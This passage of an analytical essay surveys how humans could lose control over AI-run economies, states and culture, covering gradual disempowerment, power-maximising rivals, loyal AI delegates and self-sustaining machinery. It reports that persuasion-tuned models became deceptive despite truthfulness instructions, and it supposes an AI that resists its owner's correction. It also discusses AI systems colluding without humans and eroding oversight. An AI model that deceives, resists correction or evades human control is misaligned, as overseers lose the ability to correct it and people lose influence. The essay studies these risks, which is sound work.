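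One reason is that people with good values refuse to use some tactics. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned language models to win over simulated audiences. In sales, a 6.3% increase came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to remain truthful. An honest seller might not have to give up the whole 6.3%, because some of it may have come from better writing. An honest seller may also gain sales over time if customers find out who lied to them.

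An AI that works for people also has to keep them alive. The cost of food and shelter becomes less important as an economy grows, but people can still be killed, whereas an AI with copies in 50 data centres can lose one and carry on. A rival could therefore threaten an owner to make her AI give way, and she may have no equivalent threat to use against the rival.

Some values may spread more easily than others, whatever their merits. If a rival persuades owners to adopt its aims, an AI that follows their wishes will pursue those aims too. Careful people may also lose ground because they stop to think. An owner who spends a year considering whether a strategy is cruel falls a year behind a competitor who adopts it immediately.

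### Rivals that value growth for its own sake

The hardest case for the assumption is a rival whose only goal is to grow. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts", then regretted that the name made them sound like pests and suggested "power maximisers" instead.

Suppose two investment funds each earn 10% a year. One pays out 3% of its value for people to live on, and the other reinvests everything. The first grows by 7% a year and the second by 10%, so the first fund's share shrinks, as the manual lender's did. The people could copy their rival by living on almost nothing and planning to spend the money later. But they start to fall behind as soon as they spend it, and if they never do, they have saved for nothing. A power maximiser doesn't have this problem, because it has no use for the money except to gain more power.

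An AI that wants paper clips would be easier to deal with, because it also has to stop growing at some point and build something. It would therefore gain from a treaty that kept both sides from wasting resources on an arms race. Agreement can end a negative-sum race because every participant prefers the agreed outcome. There may be no such outcome with a power maximiser, since limiting its growth takes away the only thing it wants. It might accept a limit under threat or in return for faster growth elsewhere, but allowing that faster growth would make the original problem worse.

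Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to stop such agents from arising or from becoming too powerful, even though it would be dangerous for anyone to have the power to do this. He also admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he could choose the rival with the greatest advantage. Perhaps nobody will ever build an AI whose only goal is growth. A small share could also be enough if it takes few resources to defend, because people could live well on 20% of a large economy while their rival kept the rest.

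### Whether values and competition separate

People who expect loyal AI to keep humans in control usually also expect competition to stop influencing values at some point. An AI that was far-sighted enough would see when acting on its values now would reduce its influence later. In those cases it would compete as hard as its rivals and act on its values afterwards, whatever they were.

The main objection is that the AI would have to keep the same values all that time, through many upgrades or through successors that design their own successors. Checking each new version takes time, and an AI that doesn't care which values its successors have can skip the check. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its owner's aims intact, the aims have about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. If careful checking raises the chance per generation to 99.9%, the chance of surviving all 50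 is about 95%, but a rival may have built more generations in the meantime.

A program can copy itself exactly, which gives AI an advantage over parents trying to pass their values on to their children. But an exact copy is no better than the original, and today's models have no separate part containing their aims that an engineer could move into a new design. If the objection is right, even an AI that started out loyal would tend to lose either its loyalty or its position. An AI that only wanted to make paper clips would have the same problem, so losing human control would at least be less likely to lead to a world filled with paper clips.

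In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of a future in which competition continues. He argued that human values came from competition. Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. AI systems that compete with one another might develop similar values.

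Millidge thinks this happens only under certain conditions. The competitors need roughly equal power and something to gain from working together. They must be able to communicate, remember how others behaved, and detect cheating. Their computing power must also be limited, because rules such as "don't steal" save people from calculating each time whether stealing would benefit them. AI systems may communicate and remember much better than people do. But an AI wouldn't need allies if it were stronger than all the others combined, or a rule against cheating if it could always calculate when to cheat.

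Readers of the talk objected that AI systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. One compared this to what people have done to the other beings on the planet. Another said that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge conceded that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans or lead to values people consider good.

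His argument therefore offers limited hope that the future will have good values, and even less that people will stay in control, because AI systems could be kind to people and still make all the decisions. Elsewhere in the talk, he suggests something more useful for control, which is that if most AI systems are at least roughly loyal to people, they have good reason to band together against the few that aren't.

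### Competition among AI suppliers

Competition could also help people if they can choose between AI suppliers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model.

The main condition is that the user's aims lie in the "convex hull" of the suppliers' aims. This means that some weighted average of the suppliers' aims, with no negative weights, matches hers. The average may differ from her aims by a constant, because that doesn't change how she ranks her options.

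In this example, a doctor cares only about her patients' health. Two drug companies supply AI models that advise her. Each company cares about health too, but it also gains 6 points whenever she prescribes its own drug. The table shows a patient who does better on company B's drug.

| | She prescribes A's drug | She prescribes B's drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's health | 6 | 10 |
| Company A's payoff | 12 | 10 |
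| Company B's payoff | 6 | 16 |
| Average of the two payoffs | 9 | 13 |

Company A would prefer that she choose the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the patient's health plus 3, so weighting their aims equally gives the same ranking of the drugs as hers.

Suppose half of her patients are like this one, the other half do better on A's drug by the same amount, and she can't tell them apart without AI. At first each model recommends its own company's drug to everybody, and she uses A's model. Her patients' health averages 8, so company A gets 14 and company B gets 8. Company B can do better by offering honest advice. The doctor switches to its model, average health rises to 10, and company B sells to half of the patients, which gives it 13. Company A also ends up with 13, down from 14, but it can't win her back with worse advice.

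The proof generalises this example. If the doctor were doing worse than she would with a perfectly loyal model, at least one company would gain by offering her that model's advice, so the situation would not be an equilibrium. If the best mix misses her aims by at most *ε* on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 2*ε*. With an error of 0.05, she would lose at most 0.1.

Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the suppliers share. Suppose some patients would be healthiest without any drug, scoring 10 without one and 9 with either company's drug. If the doctor prescribes each company's drug to half of these patients, each company gets 12 on average, compared with 10 if she prescribes nothing, so neither would gain by advising her honestly. AI companies may likewise all want people to rely more on AI, and no mix of their aims would cancel that shared bias.

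Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixes exist in practice. They had 100 versions of a language model rate films and compared the ratings with the average human rating. The best mix had about 71% less error than the best single version. On 1,000 ethical questions the reduction was about 52%, although there the comparison was with another AI prompt instead of a human. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the proportions matter. In the model, competition benefits the user even if they don't know the right proportions.

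The theorem assumes that suppliers commit to fixed models and reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard even to compute. It also assumes that the user makes the best possible use of what she learns, but a real doctor may not know which model gives better advice. This may be why competition had such different effects in El and Zou's simulations, where deception evidently worked on the audience.

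The original theorem also covers only one user, or many with identical aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who want different things. If suppliers can tailor their models to each person, everyone can still do nearly as well as with a loyal model, under a similar condition. But if each supplier must offer everyone the same model, there can be an equilibrium in which users get almost no useful information from the models. A supplier may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

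For human control, the more important limit is that the theorem assumes the doctor still writes the prescriptions. The suppliers compete to advise her, but she makes the final decision. The theorem doesn't cover what happens once she hands that decision over or loses her patients to a faster clinic.

### Two owners

Even if all these difficulties have solutions and a lender's owner has a capable and loyal AI, whether she has effective control still depends on what she can do after giving it her first instruction.

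An owner tells her AI to make her family as rich as possible. She can never safely revise this goal, because she had the AI built to resist changes in case a hacker or a persuasive rival tried to redirect it. Ten years later she wants to sell half of the business and restore her town's river, but the AI goes on investing. Although it has carried out her only instruction perfectly, she fails the test for effective control because she cannot order a change that the AI would not have made by itself and see the results change.

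In his exchange with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will repeat her mistakes and so lose to an AI that doesn't defer. The user may also be unable to understand a rival's subtler strategies, let alone copy them. Christiano replied that she needn't give narrow orders such as starting a car company. She could tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and it should follow the preferences she would have on reflection. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean these preferences narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe, but broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano doubted that there was a serious problem behind this.

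Control becomes difficult when the owner and her AI disagree. For example, she may order it to sell when it predicts that she would change her mind if she thought longer. If it follows its prediction, she is like the beneficiary of a trust, who may be very well looked after but isn't in charge. If it follows her order, she keeps control, along with the freedom to make mistakes that may reduce her market share.

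A second owner doesn't follow every transaction her AI delegate makes, but she understands its goals and the risks it takes, and she checks its results against records from another source. When she tells it to stop lending to casinos, the loans stop. If they didn't, she could replace it with another AI. She passes the test even though the AI makes every individual decision.

Her control depends on having another AI to turn to. If all the delegates run on the same underlying model, a new one may have the same fault as the old one. She must also be able to withstand the growth she loses while switching. If her business grows by 20% a year and stops growing for a month while she switches, it ends up about 1.5% smaller than it would have been. If it grows tenfold a year, the same month leaves it about 17% smaller.

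A rival who never checks or replaces his AI avoids these costs, so the competition that favoured lenders without loan officers may also favour owners who don't interfere. The more supervision slows her growth, the faster she loses ground to him.

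## How people could keep their rights and lose their influence

An AI delegate is most useful to someone who already has a business or savings for it to manage. Most people influence the world through their work, their votes and their spending. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could keep all their rights and still lose nearly all of this influence.

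### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. Part of the reason is explicit alignment, which comes from deliberate actions such as voting, suing or switching to another shop. The rest is implicit alignment, which comes from institutions needing people to run them.

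The manual lender is subject to both. Its customers have explicit influence because they can take their business elsewhere. It also has to pay its 42 loan officers enough to stay, because it needs them. An officer whom the owner tells to trick elderly borrowers may refuse or call a newspaper. The automated lender's AI will do neither unless somebody built it to. Likewise, a general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will fire on their neighbours, which most soldiers are unwilling to do.

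People rarely notice implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if it disappears, explicit acts lose force too. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work. An election still changes who is minister, but the new minister may depend on AI systems to draft laws, explain them to her and carry them out. AI may also fully follow harmful incentives that people follow only half-heartedly. If a lender earns money from late fees, a kind clerk may remind a customer to pay on time, but software built to maximise fees won't.

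Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this but thinks the argument is too mild. In his view, institutions already serve people badly and survive because rich societies can tolerate a lot of waste. He also thinks Kulveit and colleagues say too little about rebellion, which has always limited what rulers can do.

However, being needed doesn't guarantee people influence, and they can sometimes have influence without being needed. Foreign labourers do much of the work in the Gulf states but have almost no say in how those states treat them. Pensioners don't work, yet elected politicians are often afraid to cut pensions. Pensioners may be a poor guide to a world without work, though, because they have working relatives who vote and expect to draw a pension themselves.

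### Richer, with less say

Suppose households do 80% of the spending in an economy of size 100. AI-run companies then buy more and more from each other, until the economy has grown to 2,000 and household spending has doubled to 160. People are twice as rich, but their share of spending has fallen to 8%. Sellers would once have lost most of their income if every household boycotted them, but now they might hardly notice. Investors would also rather build power stations for data centres than better kitchens.

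Relative disempowerment means that people have a smaller share of the power, though they may live better than before. It can lead to absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need, if people and AI companies compete for the same land and energy. For example, a family whose income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 can no longer afford its food, heating and rent if their cost rises from $20,000 to $120,000. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of the world's resources.

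Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that a peaceful loss of relative power could be acceptable, or even good. Aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution, but many stayed comfortable and most other people gained. Barnett expects people to live off property and trade with AI systems, much as retirees live off savings. He points out that any one person is already helpless against the rest of society combined, and that the law protects her anyway. He adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case human power isn't the only thing to consider.

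David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 argument, draws a gloomier lesson from similar history. He told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the aristocrats saw an enormous new source of wealth appear but mostly got no share of it, and that kings started out owning everything and ended up as figureheads.

The aristocrats also had an advantage that people might lack, because the industrialists who displaced them needed the same food and air and relied on the same courts to protect their own property. Even so, revolutionaries in France and Russia killed many aristocrats. Barnett's hope is most plausible if AI systems also need property law to protect them from one another, which would give them a reason to leave it intact. If they don't, it is unclear who would enforce a person's title to her land.

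Even if Barnett is right, people could be well off without being able to change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies this outcome as permanent disempowerment if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, though it notes that this classification depends partly on which kinds of influence one thinks matter.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a government collects $200 billion a year, including $150 billion from taxes on wages. A school reform costs $10 billion a year and eventually raises wages by 10%, which brings in another $15 billion a year. The government then gains $5 billion a year, so it has a financial reason to support the reform even if its ministers don't care about children.

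Twenty years later, the government collects $800 billion, nearly all of it from AI companies and only $40 billion from taxes on wages. The same reform now brings in $4 billion, leaving the treasury with a net loss of $6 billion. A month-long general strike would once have cost about 6% of the year's revenue in lost wage taxes, but now it would cost about 0.4%. The government can afford the school reform more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to carry it out.

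States that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a language model processes), warns that AI could remove governments' incentive to look after their people, as oil has done. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on health care, schools and public jobs for their citizens. But Saudi citizens have no vote on who governs them. Their case suggests that a state that doesn't need its people's taxes may keep them comfortable without giving them influence.

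But Saudi Arabia was not a democracy when it found oil. Norway was already a democracy when it made its first big discovery in 1969, and it has remained one, although it also still taxes wages. Two countries are too few to show whether oil keeps governments undemocratic, and political scientists still disagree about it. Oil is also a milder test than AI would be, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

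Selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by spending money to keep the supporters they need, helps to explain the difference between the two countries. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) relies partly on this theory to defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend in a country of 10 million voters. A dictator who depends on 1,000 officers can give each of them $1 million. An elected leader needs just over five million votes, so she could give each supporter only about $200. She does better to spend the money on something like clean water, if it is worth $300 to each person.

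The calculation is the same whether the billion comes from wages, oil or AI. Mowshowitz also doubts that representation depends much on who pays taxes. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those Americans could still vote like anyone else. So an AI-funded state should keep serving its voters as long as elections decide who governs.

Rulers are less certain to keep holding honest elections. Goldstein and Salib discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which rich elites accept democracy because the poor might revolt. A promise to share the wealth isn't enough, because the elites could break it once the danger had passed. They give the poor the vote instead. If automated police made revolt hopeless, elites would lose this reason to share power.

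Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that AI agents working for the state may have their own goals and demand a share. Neither reply is very reassuring, because weapons that could threaten a modern state would also threaten other citizens, and AI agents that bargain for themselves won't necessarily bargain for people. Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that abolishing the vote once people have it takes broad consent or a coup. But a coup is easier when there are no soldiers who can refuse to take part, so an AI-funded state is much more dangerous if it also automates its army and police.

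People might also spend more time on politics and get less from it. Duvenaud told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people living entirely on a state basic income could improve their position only by persuading the state to pay their group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. They might then have to compete with millions of simulated beings that could live on the same resources and seem more deserving.

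### Culture without a need for workers

Cultures have always had to keep enough people alive and working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, calls this a great point. In the past, a fashion for never leaving the house would have ruined a town within weeks. If machines grew and delivered the food, the fashion could last for generations, even if it made people miserable.

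*Memetic Capture* (2026) places culture at the start of the process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that harmful culture leads to bad politics and then to weak regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and makes the culture worse. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But the work it cites dates from 2014, so it cannot settle what happened in later elections. The order is also debatable, since a company may replace its staff with AI to save money before anyone's values have changed.

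Culture has a special role in any repair, because people have to want one. Someone who grew up with AI companions and AI-written news may see no reason to limit either. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether that person had lost control of their culture or just had different tastes from their grandparents.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks culture was already going astray without AI. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* explains his view that competition between cultures used to weed out harmful customs, but that over the past few centuries many cultures have merged into a few, and famine and war now eliminate fewer of the unsuccessful ones. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had become "a bit more optimistic" about solving the problem if roughly human-level AI, or computer emulations of human minds, arrived before present civilisation fell. If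 Hanson is right, people may have less control over culture to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

### Whether people were ever in control

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. He also mentioned Hanson's worry and called the case for gradual disempowerment one of the smarter arguments he had seen. Mowshowitz replied, in part, that every system has needed people's cooperation. When a system fails people badly enough, it breaks down and they get to change or replace it.

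Cowen means something different by control than Kulveit and colleagues do. Nobody controls the price of bread, yet bakers make bread that people like because their customers are people. If most customers were machines, still nobody would control the price, but there might be much less bread. Cowen's question is a good reply to anyone who thinks humanity now controls its course and is about to give up that control. It doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, who need only the weaker claim that institutions have depended on people and may stop doing so.

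Cowen also expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with plenty of checks and balances, and he sees no sign that AI systems would collude against people. He notes that an individual has almost no bargaining power against everyone else combined, but that society rarely gangs up on anyone except extreme criminals.

Mowshowitz answers that gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. He expects competition to push many owners into setting their AI systems free, and he calls it obvious that many of these systems won't stay under human ownership. But competition is a better reason to expect owners to stop supervising their systems than to expect them to give up ownership. An investor has good reason to let an AI trade freely but very little reason to give up the profits. Owners may therefore keep their income long after they stop directing their systems, much as the British government still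 acts in the King's name. People who own nothing would have neither that income nor any control over the systems.

### How the losses could feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues think people would struggle to use one institution to repair another, because the institutions would all be weakening at once.

| | Why it needs people now | How its failure would block repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | To work and to buy | AI companies can spend more on lobbying and advertising than citizens can |
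| State | To pay taxes, fight and administer | Laws stop protecting jobs, and the state may use AI to shape opinion |
| Culture | To create ideas and pass them on | Fewer people want a repair, or agree on what is wrong |

Losses that reinforce one another can level off, however. Suppose each point of economic influence that people lose causes them to lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to about 13 and stops, with a political loss of about 7. If each point lost in one instead causes a loss of 1.1 points in the other, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the losses would be connected, but not whether the connection is strong enough for that to happen.

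The argument that people could gradually lose their influence would be weaker if they fought back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows them down, so society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. New machines have provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be good at organising. Expectations of powerful AI could even cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, that stops it from arriving.

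This is a good objection to forecasts of a smooth decline. But the Luddites lost, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived. Strikers win concessions because their employers need them back, and AI may change that. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early on, while employers still need most workers, but people will have less to complain about then. Countries that resist successfully would also face competition from those that don't, as the manual lender did.

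### What researchers have measured

The most direct evidence on dependence concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages in full and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

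Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe cases more highly than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people could make the problem worse. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original argument for gradual disempowerment.

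The study measures whether people understand their situation and act on their own values, so it can't show whether society as a whole is losing influence. By its definition, a prisoner who does both isn't disempowered. In a fully automated economy, everyone could likewise think clearly and have no effect on anything. Conversely, a person who lets an AI write her love letters could count as disempowered while holding a job that her employer can't do without.

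Economic statistics are also hard to interpret. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, had been falling in the United States for years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A further fall would fit gradual disempowerment, but also ordinary automation, in which owners of machines gain and displaced workers eventually find other jobs. Telling these apart would require checking whether institutions that have come to need people much less go on to treat them worse, even when they have the resources to avoid it. AI has been in wide use for only about four years, which is too short a time to learn much from that comparison.

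Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of Parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but a member who does this may still decide how to vote exactly as she did before. There is better evidence that many citizens had little political influence to begin with. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

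Kulveit and colleagues may therefore overestimate how healthy society was before AI. The share of American adults with the lowest level of literacy also rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, mostly before AI could have had much effect. If voters and governments already struggle to notice and fix problems, they may delegate to AI sooner and correct the results more slowly. These earlier problems also mean that a researcher who finds weak public influence in 2030 can't simply blame AI.

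### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue progressively, requiring human oversight of key decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. They also want stronger norms in favour of human agency, faster and more representative democracy, and AI delegates that represent people's interests.

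Measurement would at least warn people, but Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do about the warning. He expects companies to disguise AI income as the income of people who merely follow an AI's directions. Norms would restrain only the people who share them, and would put those people at a disadvantage. He is more hopeful about asking a trustworthy and very capable AI how to solve the problem, but people would have to build one first.

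The tax would pay for the schools and pensions that wages no longer support, but it would also create the state described above, which gets its money from AI companies and doesn't need its citizens to work. A government could reduce this danger by giving every citizen shares in AI companies and taxing the dividends. People would then have their own money for lawsuits and campaigns, and a government would have to confiscate property openly to take it away, whereas it can let a benefit shrink by not raising it with prices. The shares wouldn't make anyone's work necessary again, so they would protect people only as long as courts enforced their ownership.

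Most of these measures need a legislature that still answers to voters. *Position* argues that governments should therefore tax AI before they lose the incentive to. While most revenue still comes from wages, a finance minister who expects AI to replace workers has her own reason to support such a tax, because it could replace the lost revenue.

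## Whether people could be locked out of changing what society runs on

A legislature that answers to voters could order a bank to have people make its lending decisions again, and then learn that nobody at the bank knows how any more. Voters would still control the law, but they could no longer use it to get the change they wanted.

A substrate is the physical and organisational base on which a mind, or a society's decision-making, runs. A person's mind runs on a brain, which needs food, oxygen and a temperature of about 37 °C. The manual lender's decisions run on 42 loan officers and what they have learned from one another, while the automated lender's run on chips, electricity and a contract with an AI company. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs persists because leaving it has become impossible, or too difficult or expensive.

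There are three ways people could lose the ability to change what society runs on. They might be unable to move work back from machines to people, or from one AI system to another. Machines that maintain themselves might reshape the planet to suit their physical needs. And people who hoped to keep up with AI by changing their brains might find no acceptable way to do it.

### Why going back gets harder

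In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which a technology can win a market by luck and then keep it. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people buy it, because its makers learn to improve it and more products work with it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

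Suppose the buyers who like technology B value it 10 points more than technology A, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds half a point to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even people who like B choose A, so the lead keeps growing. To get them to choose B, a government would have to pay each of them a subsidy worth 40 points when A leads by 100 buyers, and 490 points when it leads by 1,000.

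Automated lending could build up a lead in the same way. As more lenders automate, mortgage brokers and credit agencies start supplying information in a form that suits software. Eventually they may all stop compiling borrowers' files for loan officers to read.

Lock-in of this kind makes switching harder, but a large enough benefit can still make the switch worthwhile. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this point about the standard keyboard layout, which people often cite as an inferior technology that won by luck. They found the evidence for a better layout weak, and argued that if a rival technology were much better, somebody could profit by paying for the switch.

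Changing AI suppliers involves a similar calculation. If it costs a lender $2 million to rewrite and retest its software, and the new system saves $300,000 a year, the switch takes nearly seven years to pay for itself. A payback period that long lets the old supplier raise its prices or neglect its product without losing the customer. But AI agents may make switching cheaper, because they can do much of the rewriting.

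David Collingridge described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a lender that replaces its loan officers with software could easily rehire them in the first year, but would have no reason to. Ten years later, a recession may reveal that the software misjudges borrowers, but the officers will be gone. Because harm is so hard to predict, Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

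### How long trained staff last

Suppose the automated lender keeps its 42 officers on other work but trains no new ones, and their number halves every five years as they retire or leave. If it needs at least 30% of them, or about 13, to go back to manual lending, the option closes after *t* years, where

0.5^(*t*/5) = 0.3.

This gives *t* ≈ 8.7 years. If the lender could manage with 15% of its officers, it would gain only another five years.

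The lender could keep the option open by keeping 13 officers, which would require hiring about two people a year. These officers would need to review real applications to stay in practice. At 24 a day each, they would review about 310 of the 1,000 daily applications and cost about $4,200 a day, compared with $13,300 for officers to review all 1,000. A rival that lets its last officers retire saves that $4,200, so competition discourages this precaution too.

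The example assumes that the remaining officers stay as skilled as they were. Medicine offers some evidence on whether they would. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors who regularly used such a tool became worse at finding adenomas without it.

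Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool in late 2021 and kept it active on only some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

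A drop of six points within months is alarming, but the later period involved different, slightly younger patients, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences may remain and notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

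A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

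Another study followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in their unaided work. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning. It treated the Polish result as a warning from one non-randomised study, which can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

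For trained people who keep practising, the loss of skill seems modest and may be temporary. But every doctor in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to do the job before the AI arrived. These studies can't show what happens when a whole generation never learns the job, which is how the lender loses its officers.

### Machines that no longer need people

A lender without loan officers can still train new ones, given enough time and money. The philosopher Forrest Landry's theory of substrate needs convergence describes a lock-out that no amount of money could reverse. Remmelt Ellen explained the theory for AI safety researchers in *The Control Problem* (2023), and Will Petillo reduced it to nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), without taking a position on whether the steps are true.

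The theory concerns machinery that learns and can make its own replacement parts without human help. Nobody has built such machinery. Ellen treats it as a population of parts, including software, robots, mines and chip factories, instead of a single machine. In plain words, the steps are:

1. No system can fully observe, predict or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee.
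3. As a result, some of its parts will come to promote growth more than the system intended.
4. Evolution favours those parts over the ones that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that are best at meeting their own needs replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
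9. The machinery therefore ends up destroying all life, whatever values its makers gave it.

The argument doesn't require any machine to want to hurt people. Suppose a software update happens to make a factory produce more of the chips that run that update. The update will spread, much as a useful gene does, even if nothing in the system planned it. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives general reasons for the estimate, such as that factories can copy hardware in days or months while people take decades to raise a child, but no calculation.

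Step 7 needs more support. Ellen notes that making chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C and that chips run best when very cold, while people need roughly room temperature. But a factory can keep its furnace behind a wall, and people already live near chip factories.

Unlimited growth would be a more serious problem. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines started at 20 terawatts and increased their use by 10% a year, their use would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight after 43 years. Their waste heat would then warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air does now. Machines that ran on sunlight the ground would have absorbed anyway would add much less heat. So step 7 is plausible only if the machinery keeps growing on Earth.

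### How much control is enough

Most critics reject step 5, according to *Lenses of Control*, Petillo's follow-up. Ellen defends the step by describing control as a loop in which a system has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its values, and correct its course. Each stage misses something, and if each handles 99% of harmful effects correctly, about 5% still get through. Ellen adds that error correction removes only the harmful variants it can detect, so the undetectable ones are left to spread.

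This shows that control is always incomplete, but it can still be enough. A variant that grows by 10% in each generation dies out if the system removes one copy in ten, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than 1. An undetectable variant would escape, but one that makes the Earth uninhabitable has to use land or energy or change the air, which is hard to hide. Ellen's best reply would be that thousands of small effects might add up before anyone understood their cause.

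In an online comment, Petillo expressed the dilemma as

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*.

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, with positive values meaning good effects. The exponent *a* is how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* is how fast the amount it has to control grows. With *x* = 10, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.9, *y* is about +21, and swapping the exponents makes it about −21. Whether the effect is good or bad depends entirely on which exponent is larger, and nobody has measured either one.

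According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's series, the theory holds that machinery of this kind can't be compatible with life even in principle. Establishing that would require a proof, but Ellen's article leaves out the formal reasoning, and Petillo argues only that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of step 5, a defender of the theory asked for patience, saying people first had to understand the shape of the argument.

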